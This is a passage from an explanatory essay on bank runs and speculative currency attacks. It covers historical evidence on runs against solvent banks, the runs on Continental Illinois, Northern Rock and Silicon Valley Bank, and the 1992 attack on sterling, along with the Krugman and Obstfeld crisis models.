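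A clearinghouse could also refuse to help a bank. In May 1893 the Chicago clearinghouse turned down the Chemical National Bank because it couldn't satisfy itself that the bank was solvent. The bank failed, but its depositors eventually got all their money back.

### What the accounts and the examiners showed

The same three economists had already studied bank failures, with or without runs. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, used the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. In the years before a typical bank failed, its bad loans grew, its profits shrank, and it relied more and more on expensive borrowing.

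These signs predicted failure well. Before deposit insurance, predictions based on banks' accounts and general economic conditions scored 0.86 on the measure described above for failures within a year, and they did almost as well when the economists used only data from earlier years. They also predicted failures with large withdrawals about as well as other failures. If runs had ruined banks at random, those failures should have been harder to predict.

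A forecaster using this method could have identified two thirds of the banks that failed in the next year, while wrongly flagging one in ten of the banks that survived. But failures were so rare that about 19 of every 20 flagged banks would have survived the year. Publishing a list of the flagged banks would have exposed many survivors to a run.

The banks' accounts were public, so depositors could have seen much of this. Correia and colleagues infer that depositors were often slow to react, since alert ones would have withdrawn their money from the worst banks long before the accounts looked so bad.

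Federal examiners also recorded why national banks had failed. They usually blamed losses, fraud or economic conditions, and attributed under 2 percent of failures to runs or a shortage of cash. However, these records leave out 1932 and 1933, when some of the worst panics happened. An examiner who found bad loans in a closed bank would naturally blame the loans, even if the bank could have carried them for years without a run.

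### How far the evidence goes

The sample of 53 non-fundamental runs is small. A failure rate of 11 percent means about six failures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 18 percent. The zero failure rate for strong banks is even less certain. If a third of the 53 banks were strong, there were about 18 of them, and all 18 could easily have survived even if the true failure rate were 10 percent.

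The models' method of identifying these runs probably makes them look less dangerous than they were. The instructions required an article to describe specific misinformation and indicate that it was false. A newspaper could easily do that after the bank had survived. If the bank had failed, reporters would have found its bad loans, and the models might have attributed the run to them. The Clovis case shows that this didn't always happen, but the sample could still be missing some false alarms that ended in bank failure.

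The 53 cases are the closest anyone has come to a sample of sunspot runs, but most also differ from the runs Diamond and Dybvig described because they involved errors that somebody could correct. A newspaper that had confused Minneapolis with Memphis could print a correction, but a correction may not stop depositors who run only because they expect others to.

The definition of failure matters too. For national banks, Correia and colleagues count a failure only when the government appointed a receiver. The Metropolitan National Bank of New York had a run in May 1884, on the same day as the Second National, and closed. The clearinghouse examined it and lent to it, it reopened the next day, and a federal examiner declared it sound. It then lost nearly 90 percent of its deposits over the summer, and its owners wound it up in November. The database records this as a run without failure, although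 the run and the temporary closure seem to have destroyed a solvent bank. It is unclear how many other banks that survived runs ended this way.

Survival also depended on outside help. When clearinghouses inspected banks' books to choose which to rescue, good fundamentals saved a bank partly by making it more likely to get help. Without that help, more strong banks might have failed. This fits the Diamond–Dybvig model, in which suspending payments or borrowing from a lender of last resort can protect a sound bank. Strong banks with these defences usually survived, but the evidence doesn't establish whether they would have survived without them.

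Banks' defences against runs may have changed after the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. About 35 percent of runs ended in bank failure between 1863 and 1913, compared with about 60 percent from 1914 to 1928 and 63 percent from 1929 to early March 1933. Correia and colleagues suggest that the Federal Reserve may have prevented runs on healthy banks, so the remaining runs were on weak ones. Or it may have displaced the private arrangements that used to save banks, which would make Friedman and Schwartz's account of the Depression more plausible.

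The hardest problem is that weak banks often survived. Even banks in the worst twentieth for both solvency and reliance on expensive borrowing had only a 27 percent chance of failing within three years. After a run, however, most of the weakest tenth failed within weeks. Some of these runs probably followed news of losses that would have closed the bank anyway, but other banks might have recovered if their depositors had stayed.

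*Failing Banks* offers a rough limit on how often runs ruined solvent banks. Receivers recovered an average of only 52 percent of the book value of failed banks' assets, which usually wasn't enough to pay what the banks owed. If closing a bank destroys none of its value, runs on weak but solvent banks account for less than 8 percent of failures before deposit insurance. The share rises to 22 percent if closing destroys a fifth of the value. Correia and colleagues call both assumptions extreme, but the share would be higher still if closing a bank in the depths of the Depression destroyed more than a fifth of its value.

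Friedman and Schwartz also made a claim about the whole economy that comparing individual banks can't settle. If runs reduce lending and bankrupt local businesses, they make other banks' loans worse, and those banks will look weak in the next year's accounts. If one of them later failed, weak fundamentals would seem to be the cause, even though an earlier panic had damaged them. Correia and colleagues found that manufacturing in a city fell by about 5 percent in the year after a run on a weak bank and hardly changed after a run on a strong one. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the run from the effect of whatever had hurt the local economy.

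### What a false alarm could do

False reports did start runs, so predicting a run could cause one even at a strong bank, but predicting that the bank would fail usually did not make it fail. Friedman and Schwartz's account of panic ruining sound banks therefore fits few individual cases, although it may fit more in the Depression than before it.

Even when a bank survived a non-fundamental run, its deposits and loans each fell by about 5 percent of its assets. Deposits recovered within two years, but lending was still about 5 percent lower after three, so some borrowers presumably had to find credit elsewhere. There was no clear loss across the city as a whole, because the money moved to other banks.

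A false rumour could close a weak bank without being the underlying cause of its failure. The rumour in Clovis was false, but the bank was probably already beyond saving, and the run mainly affected when it closed. A forecast was more dangerous to a weak but solvent bank with no rich owner and no clearinghouse nearby, because that bank might have survived if nobody had predicted its failure.

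## Continental Illinois, Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank: runs that followed news

Deposit insurance made runs by small savers rare in the United States, but it never fully covered the large deposits of companies, banks and investment funds. These large depositors ran on Continental Illinois in Chicago in 1984 and on Silicon Valley Bank in California in 2023. At Northern Rock, an English mortgage bank, professional lenders pulled out in August 2007, a month before ordinary savers queued in the street. All three runs followed news, much of it true.

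### Continental Illinois, May 1984

By 1981 Continental had become the largest lender to American companies. It had also bought about $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that lent to speculative oil and gas ventures. Penn Square failed in July 1982, and many of its loans turned out to be nearly worthless. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, describes these events in *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* (1997).

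Continental had few ordinary savers, partly because Illinois law didn't let banks open branches. It relied on large short-term deposits that it had to keep renewing, and after Penn Square failed it raised more and more of them abroad. According to the FDIC's history, *Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company*, insurance covered only about $3 billion of what the bank owed, and more than $30 billion was uninsured. In the first quarter of 1984 its nonperforming loans, on which borrowers had fallen behind, rose by $400 million to $2.3 billion. It avoided reporting a loss only by selling its credit card business.

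On 8 May a Dow Jones news service carried a rumour that Continental might fail, together with the bank's denial. Reuters reported that banks in the Netherlands, West Germany, Switzerland and Japan were charging Continental more for loans. The next day Commodity News Service reported that a Japanese bank was thinking of buying Continental. American investment bankers may have started that story by asking, on their own initiative, whether anyone in Japan was interested. According to a widely repeated account, a Japanese news agency then translated "rumours" of bankruptcy as a "disclosure".

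A takeover by a strong bank would have been good for Continental's lenders, but the report also implied that Continental needed rescuing. Japanese and European lenders quickly withdrew their money. People at the Chicago Board of Trade heard that Continental's traders had been called off the floor, although the traders were in plain view across the bond pit. The exchange's clearing house withdrew $50 million. The wire services reported that too, and American depositors joined the run.

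By Friday 11 May Continental had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve to replace lost deposits. On Monday 14 May it announced a $4.5 billion credit line from 16 large banks, but the withdrawals continued. On Thursday 17 May the FDIC promised to protect all of the bank's depositors and other general creditors, however large their claims.

Carlson and Rose (2016), in *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?*, used daily records to measure the run. Between 8 and 17 May, Continental lost about $10 billion, or 30 percent, of its private funding, at a rate of about $1.1 billion a day. The guarantee slowed the run to about $100 million a day but did not end it. Another $7 billion had left by 26 July, when the FDIC announced that it would take an 80 percent stake in the bank's parent company.

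Carlson and Rose also studied which of 109 American banks with money in Continental withdrew it in May. Banks with more money there relative to their size were no more likely to withdraw, so fear of loss doesn't explain much of the pattern. Smaller banks, banks farther from Chicago and banks that already held plenty of cash and Treasury securities withdrew more. Carlson and Rose suggest that nearby banks may have had better relationships with Continental. Distant banks may also have known little about it beyond what the wire services reported, though the data can't confirm this.

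After the guarantee, banks with relatively large deposits in Continental became more likely to withdraw them. They may have doubted the FDIC's promise, which was brief and short on detail, or they may not have wanted the press to identify them as large creditors of a troubled bank, which could be a reason to withdraw even if repayment was certain.

Without the wire reports, Continental would probably have survived May 1984, but its prospects were poor. Foreign banks had raised their rates before Reuters reported it, bad loans were still growing, and the rating agency Moody's had just announced another review of Continental's debt. The rescue eventually wiped out most of the shareholders' investment and cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion, which suggests that the loans were worth less than the bank owed. These losses are imperfect evidence of the bank's condition before the run, because the run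 did damage and some of the loans kept deteriorating afterwards.

William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC at the time, later said that Continental would have had a substantial chance of surviving if its directors had replaced the management and written off the bad loans in 1982. Much of that chance had presumably gone by 1984. The reports greatly affected when the bank failed but probably had little effect on whether it failed.

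### Northern Rock, September 2007

Northern Rock was a building society, a savings and mortgage bank owned by its members, until 1997. It then grew so fast that by June 2007 savers' deposits provided only 23 percent of its funding. Most of the rest came from selling bonds backed by its mortgages and from borrowing in financial markets, often for less than a year.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas announced it was closing three funds that had invested in risky American mortgages. Lending between banks almost stopped. Northern Rock had hardly any such mortgages, but it borrowed from the same lenders as institutions that did. It warned its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), on 13 August, and the Bank of England heard the next day.

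Milne and Wood (2008), in *Shattered on the Rock?*, reconstructed the following month from testimony to Parliament. Northern Rock tried to borrow in the markets and looked for a buyer. One large bank showed interest but wanted a loan of about £30 billion from the Bank of England, and it made no firm offer. By 10 September both efforts had failed. Northern Rock was due to issue £5 billion of mortgage bonds on Monday 17 September, but nobody would buy them, so it needed central bank money by then to avoid defaulting.

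The authorities planned to announce the loan on Monday 17 September, which would give Northern Rock time to expand its website's capacity. On Thursday 13 September rumours began to circulate in the markets, and at 4 pm officials moved the announcement to 7 am on Friday. At 8.30 that evening the BBC reported that the bank had asked for and received emergency support. The official statement followed on Friday morning and added that the FSA judged Northern Rock to be solvent.

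Queues formed outside branches that day. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) describes how the bank's website then collapsed and callers reported jammed phone lines. Savers withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of their deposits, over three days, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). On Monday 17 September the government said it would guarantee savers' deposits, and the queues disappeared. Savers still withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

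Joining the queue made sense because British deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. A saver with £35,000 could lose £3,300, and someone with more could also lose everything above £35,000. If Northern Rock had gone into insolvency proceedings, savers would also have waited months for their money.

### Shin's argument that the decisive run came first

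Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, argues that the decisive run happened when professional lenders declined to renew their loans. Savers queued only after the central bank had stepped in, although the television pictures suggested that their panic had ruined the bank. Branch deposits fell by 46 percent during 2007, less than postal accounts (57 percent) or offshore and other accounts (67 percent), but more than internet and telephone accounts (38 percent).

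Between June and December, Northern Rock's short- and medium-term market borrowing fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion, and savers' deposits fell by almost as much, from £24.4 billion to £10.5 billion. These totals don't settle the matter, because the two falls are similar in size and the figures combine withdrawals from before and after the BBC report. Shin's case rests on the order of events. Northern Rock needed the emergency loan before anyone queued, which is hard to dispute.

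Shin also doubts that the lenders' run was self-fulfilling in Diamond and Dybvig's sense, where each lender leaves mainly because the others might. Suppose a lender has lost money on American mortgages. To reduce its overall risk, it cuts its lending to everyone, including borrowers whose condition hasn't changed. If many lenders do this at once, a bank with long-term mortgages and short-term debts can't replace the money. The effect on Northern Rock was a run, but it didn't require anyone to predict that the bank would fail.

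Northern Rock was especially exposed because its owners had supplied so little of its funding. In June 2007 its assets were 58 times its ordinary shareholders' stake. Suppose lenders advance £98 against every £100 of assets, so the owners must supply £2. If lenders become nervous and advance only £96, the same £2 supports only £50 of assets. The borrower must then find new capital or sell half of what it owns, and Northern Rock could do neither quickly.

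Shin accepts that poor coordination among many creditors makes any run worse. Some lenders may well have refused to renew because they expected others to refuse. But they were responding to a freeze across the whole market, which no particular forecast about Northern Rock had caused.

### What the BBC report changed

The BBC's report had very little effect on when the public learned of the loan. Without it, savers would have heard ten and a half hours later, from the official announcement. Officials had already decided that afternoon to announce early, so the report can't have caused that decision.

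The leak may have had more effect on how people took the news. Northern Rock's chairman, Matt Ridley, told Parliament that customers would have been considerably less worried by a planned announcement on Monday. Adam Applegarth, the chief executive, called the leak the start of the run. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, said that it had made orderly support for a solvent bank look like panic. All three had reason to blame the leak, but they could still be right about its effect. Robert Peston, the BBC journalist who broke the story, told MPs that he did not believe his reporting had led to the bank's collapse (BBC News, *I did not cause Rock run*, 2009).

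These claims are compatible, because Ridley and Applegarth were talking about the queues and Peston was talking about the collapse. A calmer announcement might have reduced withdrawals, but savers would still have learned that their bank couldn't fund itself without emergency help, and the markets Northern Rock depended on would have stayed closed. The House of Commons Treasury Committee blamed the directors' "reckless business model" for the bank's difficulties. It also criticised the authorities for taking days rather than hours to announce the support, and for not planning a guarantee in advance.

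The savers' run forced the government to guarantee deposits and the Bank of England to lend more. Without the run, Northern Rock might have had longer to look for a buyer, but it would have depended on public money while it looked. The bank could no longer survive unaided by the time the BBC reported the loan.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value, because new ones paid more. By the end of the year, the bonds the bank meant to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed. Its equity, the amount by which its assets exceeded its debts on paper, was about $16 billion.

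About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. Marketplace (2023), an American business news programme, compared the bank to Continental Illinois, which also had a concentrated group of depositors with balances above the insurance limit.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, after Moody's had warned of a possible downgrade, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. It planned to raise $2.25 billion, mostly by selling new shares. On Thursday its share price fell by 60 percent and the share sale failed. Venture capital investors advised the companies they had funded to move their money, and the advice spread through emails, group chats and Twitter. Depositors withdrew $42 billion that day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that the bank expected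 depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed the bank that morning, and on Sunday the government promised to protect all its depositors.

The speed was new. The daily averages below are simple divisions of the totals.

| Run | Period | Withdrawn | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental, before the guarantee | 8 to 17 May 1984 | $10 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Continental, after the guarantee | 17 May to 26 July 1984 | $7 billion | $0.1 billion |
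| Northern Rock savers, before the guarantee | three days from 14 September 2007 | £4.6 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Northern Rock savers, after the guarantee | 18 to 30 September 2007 | £4.4 billion | £0.3 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | $42 billion | $42 billion |

A start-up lost almost nothing by moving its money for a week, but might be unable to pay its staff if it stayed and the bank closed. Its founders also knew that hundreds of other founders were getting the same advice. The messages were forecasts of what other depositors would do, and their readers could make them come true by withdrawing their money, even if the messages contained no new facts about the bonds.

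Whether the bank would have survived without the announcement and the messages depends on how patient its depositors would have been. When new bonds pay 4 a year, a ten-year bond that cost 100 and pays 1.5 a year would sell for about 80. A bank that must sell it to repay depositors loses about 20. If depositors leave their money in the bank for ten years at 0.5 percent interest, the bank earns 1 a year and gets its 100 back. The same bond can therefore belong to an insolvent bank or a modestly profitable one. The solvency of a bank like this depends partly on expectations, so the counterfactual test can't start from a measure of solvency that is independent of them.

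Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) point out in *Bank Failures* that an insolvent bank can stay open if enough of its depositors are inattentive. Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts had shown its bond losses for months, but most of its depositors did nothing until March. On this view, the announcement alerted them and brought forward a failure that was already likely. Start-ups were also spending cash faster than they could raise it, so the bank would probably have had to sell bonds and reveal losses at some point in 2023.

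But a later disclosure might not have caused a run of this size. If the bank had secured the new capital before announcing the loss, or had arranged in advance to borrow more from the Federal Reserve, it might have had time to shrink slowly. Of the three banks, this is the one whose survival, and not just the timing of its failure, is most likely to have depended on expectations. It is impossible to tell from one bank how much of the effect came from its own announcement and how much from the investors' messages.

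### Twitter and the other banks

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Anthony Cookson and four co-authors measured how much Twitter users had discussed each listed American bank before the run. They compared the banks' share price losses in March, allowing for differences in bond losses and uninsured deposits. Banks that had been discussed more lost more of their market value, and the difference was larger at banks that already had the weaknesses that make a run likely.

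They also followed events hour by hour. Heavier discussion of a bank predicted further falls in its share price, and falls followed negative tweets even sooner. The effect was stronger for tweets about contagion and those from members of the start-up community, who were likely to be depositors. Cookson and his co-authors read this as a sign that depositors were using Twitter to communicate during the run.

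Measuring exposure before the run avoids counting tweets prompted by a bank's collapse. But much-discussed banks may have differed in some other way, for example by having more customers in technology. In the hourly results, tweets and share prices may both be responding to the same news, and share prices are only a proxy for withdrawals. The study makes it plausible that Twitter amplified the run, particularly at vulnerable banks, but it can't establish that any bank would have survived without Twitter.

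The lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures* cite work by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, who found runs on 22 banks in the spring of the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Most of the 22 survived. Weak banks and banks with publicly traded shares were more likely to suffer a run. The link to traded shares makes sense if a falling share price acts as a public signal.

### Denials, reassurance and silence

Officials and managers tried to calm depositors in all three runs, mostly without success. During Continental's run, the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, stated that his office knew of no significant change in the bank's condition. This broke with the office's policy of not commenting on individual banks. It had last made such a statement in 1974, about Franklin National, which later failed. At Northern Rock, savers queued on the day the FSA declared the bank solvent. Silicon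 Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked investors on the Thursday to stay calm, and depositors withdrew $42 billion that day.

The statements did not necessarily cause these runs, since people issue reassurances when a run is already likely. But a reassurance can backfire, because depositors can infer that someone in authority thinks they need reassuring, and they know that every other depositor has heard the same thing. A public forecast that a bank will be fine can therefore be self-defeating even if it is an honest account of the bank's loans.

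Guarantees worked better than statements of opinion. At Continental and Northern Rock, they cut withdrawals sharply because they reduced what depositors stood to lose. But withdrawals didn't end, which fits poorly with the simple prediction that full insurance stops a run at once. Some of Northern Rock's later withdrawals were presumably requests that savers had sent by post before the guarantee. Others may have come from people who trusted the government to pay eventually but didn't want to wait.

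The FSA called the Bank of England "the angel of death" because news that a lender was talking to it might start a run, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England financial crisis minutes*. *King questioned over Northern Rock debacle* reports that Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, said four laws together had prevented the Bank from lending to Northern Rock in secret.

Newspapers sometimes withheld stories voluntarily. Alex Brummer, the *Daily Mail*'s City editor, told MPs that his paper had obtained a document about an emergency process for closing Northern Rock, Press Gazette reported. People "at the highest level" urged the paper not to publish, and it agreed. Nobody can know whether the story would have set off another run. But when newspapers stay silent, depositors who would have withdrawn their money on learning the truth leave it in a bank that may fail, while better-informed lenders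 get out.

Peter Rodgers, the Bank of England's outgoing head of communications, told its governing body in 2008 that the Bank's communications during the run had not worked. According to minutes later reported by The Independent, he added that even good communications could not have made up for the lack of a legal framework for dealing with a run by depositors.

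## The attack on sterling in 1992

A currency peg is a government's promise to hold its currency at or near a fixed exchange rate. It exposes the central bank to something like a bank run, because the bank must buy its own currency from anyone who wants to sell, using a limited stock of foreign money. On 16 September 1992, later called Black Wednesday, traders sold so many pounds that the British government gave up its peg the same day.

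### What Britain had promised

In October 1990, Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), whose members kept their currencies within bands around agreed rates. Most bands allowed movements of 2.25 percent either way, but sterling's allowed 6 percent (Danielsson, *Currency Crisis Models*, 2013). Sterling's central rate was 2.95 German marks, so the government had promised not to let the pound fall below about 2.78. If the pound reached that floor, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with its foreign reserves. The German central bank, the Bundesbank, was supposed to lend marks to countries under pressure.

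The government hoped the peg would bring down inflation, which was above 10 percent when Britain joined. British firms that raised their prices faster than German ones could no longer count on a falling pound to keep their exports cheap. By the summer of 1992 inflation was below 4 percent.

But the peg also tied British interest rates to German ones. After reunification in 1990, the German government spent heavily in the east, and its budget went from near balance in 1989 to a deficit of about 3 percent of national income in 1991. The Bundesbank raised interest rates to hold down inflation. Britain was in a recession, with unemployment at about 10 percent, and needed lower rates. If it had cut them below Germany's, investors would have moved their money into marks and pushed the pound towards its floor. Raising rates would have hurt homeowners, because most British mortgages had variable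 rates.

### How a trader profits from a devaluation

A trader who expects the pound to fall borrows pounds, sells them for marks, and later buys back enough pounds to repay the loan. Suppose the trader borrows £100 million and sells it at the floor for 278 million marks. If the pound then falls to 2.50 marks, as it roughly did by the end of September, buying back £100 million costs 250 million marks and leaves the trader with 28 million marks, or about £11.2 million.

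The trader pays British interest on the loan and earns German interest on the marks. Even with British rates at 15 percent and German rates at 9.5 percent, the trader loses only about £0.2 million in interest on £100 million over two weeks. If the peg holds, the pound might rise by 1 percent, and the trader would lose another £1 million.

The trader therefore risks about £1.2 million to gain about £11 million, so on average the trade pays if the chance of devaluation is above roughly 10 percent. A forecaster who put the chance at 20 percent would be predicting that the peg would probably survive, but would still give every reader a reason to attack it.

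### From the Danish vote to Black Wednesday

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the plan for a single European currency. France then called its own referendum for 20 September, and some opinion polls suggested that French voters might reject it too. Governments were putting up with high interest rates partly to qualify for the single currency. If the plan collapsed, they would have less reason to defend their pegs, so traders wanted to sell before the French vote.

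In July the Bundesbank raised its discount rate, one of its main lending rates, to 8.75 percent. Early in September the British government arranged to borrow about £7 billion in foreign currency to support the pound. Finland let its currency float on 8 September, and two days later the British prime minister, John Major, said publicly that devaluing would betray the country's future. Italy devalued the lira by 7 percent on 13 September, and the Bundesbank cut its discount rate by half a point the next day.

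On the evening of 15 September, news agencies reported that the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, had given an interview in which he did not rule out that one or two currencies might still come under pressure before the French vote. He did not name sterling, and the Bundesbank said he had not authorised the wording, but traders took him to mean the pound and sold it heavily overnight.

Schlesinger's remark was a public forecast about the peg and also evidence about its defences. The Bundesbank could supply unlimited marks, and its president seemed to be suggesting that it wouldn't spend many of them on sterling. Traders therefore learned much more from his remark than they would have from the same prediction by a newspaper columnist.

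The Bank of England bought pounds from early Wednesday morning. At 11 am the government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent. In the early afternoon it announced a rise to 15 percent for the next day, but the pound stayed at its floor. That evening the chancellor of the exchequer, Norman Lamont, announced that Britain was suspending its membership of the ERM. The 15 percent rate never took effect, and rates were back at 10 percent the next day. The French approved the treaty that Sunday with 51 percent of the vote, so the rejection that traders had feared most never happened.

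The best-known seller was the investor George Soros, who had his own theory of how traders' beliefs change markets. Soros told *The Times* in October 1992 that his funds' position had reached almost $10 billion and that he had planned to sell more. The funds made about $1 billion from the fall in sterling. A trader that large can make an attack more likely to succeed, partly because others may copy the trade, but many banks, companies and pension funds were also selling.

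Estimates of what the Bank spent vary widely. *Monetary Stabilization in Cryptocurrencies* (2019) puts it at $15 billion in a single day. The Bank received pounds in return, so it did not lose all of this money. Danielsson and Treasury papers released in 2005 both put the eventual loss at £3.3 billion. About £0.8 billion of this came from trading losses. Most of the rest was profit the Treasury would have made if it had kept its foreign currency while the pound fell.

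### Krugman's doomed peg

Paul Krugman published the first standard model of such attacks in 1979, in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*. In it, a government covers a permanent budget deficit by printing money. People exchange the extra money they don't want to hold for foreign currency at the central bank, so the bank's reserves shrink year after year. The peg is certain to fail because the government never changes its policy.

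The attack comes before the reserves run out. In the simplified version that Michalski (2018) sets out in *Currency crises*, reserves start at $R_0$ and fall by $\mu$ a year, and the peg collapses after

$$T = \frac{R_0}{\mu} - b$$

years, where $b$ measures how sharply people cut their holdings of a currency once it starts to lose value.

Suppose reserves start at 20 and fall by 4 a year, and $b$ is 1. Without an attack, the reserves would last five years. When they ran out, the currency would begin to lose value steadily, so people would want to hold less of it and its price would drop at once. Anyone who sold the day before would avoid that drop, so everyone would try to sell the day before, and then the day before that. This moves the attack back to the end of the fourth year, when the central bank has 4 units of reserves left, exactly the amount by which people want to cut their holdings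 of the currency. They buy all 4 units together, and the currency starts to slide without a sudden drop. An earlier attack would lose money, because the currency would rise if it floated.

Someone who knew the government's budget could correctly predict the date of this attack years in advance, and publishing the prediction would change nothing. The deficit causes the collapse, and the attack brings it forward by a year.

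This model fits Britain poorly. Feenstra and Taylor point out in their textbook that the European countries under attack in 1992 were unlikely to be printing money to pay for deficits. Michalski asks why a solvent government would run out of reserves when it could borrow more. Sterling also fell suddenly, by about 10 percent in two weeks, whereas the model predicts no sudden drop.

### Obstfeld's reluctant government

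Maurice Obstfeld developed an alternative in which an attack can break a peg that would otherwise have lasted. In *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Obstfeld, 1986), this can happen because traders expect the government to print more money after a successful attack. In *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) and *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995; journal version 1996), the government either defends the peg or abandons it, whichever does less harm.

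In the main version, as Michalski describes it, workers and firms agree on wages before they know whether the government will devalue. If they expect a devaluation, they set higher wages to offset the price rises it would bring. If the government then keeps the peg, those wages are too high and unemployment rises, so expecting a devaluation makes the peg harder to keep.

Let $g$ be the gap between the output the government wants and what the economy would produce if everyone trusted the peg. A recession widens $g$. Let $e$ be the devaluation that people expect, in percent. The costs to the government are

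$$\text{keeping the peg: } (g+e)^2 \qquad \text{devaluing: } \frac{\chi}{1+\chi}(g+e)^2 + c,$$

where $\chi$ is how much the government dislikes inflation compared with lost output, and $c$ is the fixed cost of breaking its promise, such as political embarrassment. If it devalues, it chooses a devaluation of $(g+e)/(1+\chi)$.

The table uses invented values, $\chi = 1$ and $c = 8$, and assumes that everyone knows $g$ in advance.

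| Output gap | Expected devaluation | Cost of keeping the peg | Cost of devaluing | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8.5 | keeps the peg |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | keeps the peg |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 12.5 | keeps the peg |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 26 | devalues by 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 20.5 | devalues by 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 58 | devalues by 5 |

The government keeps the peg with a gap of 1 and devalues with a gap of 5, whatever people expect. With a gap of 3, it does what people expect, whether that is no devaluation or a 3 percent devaluation. For these values, both outcomes are possible whenever the gap is between 2 and 4. A deeper recession can therefore move a country from a safe peg to a vulnerable one without making devaluation certain.

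Expectations of devaluation made the pound harder to defend mainly through their effect on interest rates. Suppose investors see a one in four chance that a currency will fall by 10 percent within a month. To hold it for that month, they need about 2.5 percent in extra interest, or 30 percent a year. The rise from 12 to 15 percent that Britain announced on 16 September 1992 would have added only a quarter of a percent a month, which was far too little to compensate investors for holding pounds but enough to hurt anyone with a mortgage. Sweden, which had pegged its currency without joining the ERM, raised its overnight rate to 500 percent on the same day and kept its peg for another two months.

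Traders may also have inferred from the two interest-rate rises how worried the government was. Chamley (2012) finds in a theoretical model that a central bank's trading may defend a peg if nobody observes it, because speculators then have less information to coordinate on. Britain, by contrast, announced each step. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (2026) finds that a limited defence, used only when traders are pessimistic, can create two self-consistent views of how much protection the currency will get. The model uses constructed numbers, so it shows that this is possible but does not measure how often it happens.

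### Three levels of reserves

Obstfeld's 1996 article also contains a small game without wages or interest rates. Two traders each hold 6 units of a country's currency. Each can keep them or sell them to the central bank for foreign money, and selling costs 1 unit. If the traders use up the reserves that the government has committed to the peg, the foreign money gains 50 percent against the local currency.

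Suppose first that the reserves are 20. The traders have only 12 units between them, so they can't break the peg even if both sell. A trader who sells loses the cost of 1, so both hold and the peg survives.

With reserves of 6, either trader can break the peg alone. A lone seller gets all 6 units of reserves, gains 3 when the currency falls, and keeps 2 after the cost of selling. If both sell, each gets 3 units, gains 1.5 and keeps 0.5. Selling is better whatever the other trader does, so both sell and the peg falls.

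When reserves are 10, a lone seller can't break the peg and loses 1, the cost of selling. If both traders sell, each gets 5 units of reserves and gains 2.5, which leaves 1.5 after that cost. So each trader does best by making the same choice as the other, whether that is to sell or to hold.

| Reserves | Payoff from selling alone | Payoff to each if both sell | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
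| 20 | −1 | −1 | peg holds |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | peg falls |
| 10 | −1 | 1.5 | peg holds or falls |

Chamley compares a fixed exchange rate to an invitation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt it together. The comparison fits the case with 10 units of reserves, where a trader who thinks the other will sell with probability $q$ expects to gain $1.5q - (1-q)$ from selling, which is positive if $q$ is above 0.4. If both traders believe a published forecast of 0.5, both will sell and the peg is certain to fall. With reserves of 20 or 6, the same forecast would not affect whether they sell.

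Reserves in this game are the amount the government is willing to spend, which may be much less than it could borrow. Nobody outside the British government knew how much it was willing to spend in September 1992, and ministers may not have known themselves until they had to decide. This makes it hard to say which of the three games traders were playing.

### Looking for warning signs

Barry Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Charles Wyplosz tested whether attacks followed bad policy. In *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates* (1994), they studied 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. They identified attacks by large movements in exchange rates, interest rates and reserves, so their list included attacks that governments beat off as well as those that succeeded. (A list of devaluations alone would have had the same fault as a list of bank failures that leaves out the runs banks survived.)

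Outside the ERM, countries under attack differed from calm ones in the ways Krugman's 1979 model predicts. Within the ERM, the three economists found few significant differences between crises and calm periods in budget deficits, money growth and similar measures. This fits Obstfeld's model better than Krugman's. But the ERM had few crises, so they could easily have missed a real difference, and the figures can't measure how willing a government was to tolerate unemployment.

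Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz later found in *Contagious Currency Crises* (1996) that an attack on one country raised the chance of an attack elsewhere by about 8 percentage points. This could happen because traders take one collapse as a signal to attack the next currency. But a devaluation also weakens a neighbour's fundamentals by making its exports less competitive.

Rose and Lars Svensson used interest rates to infer investors' expectations in *European Exchange Rate Credibility before the Fall* (1994), and found little sign that investors doubted the ERM before late August 1992. Britain's recession and Germany's high interest rates were already well known by then. Either investors had been slow to see the danger, or their expectations changed much faster than the fundamentals did.

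### Krugman's doubts and the replies

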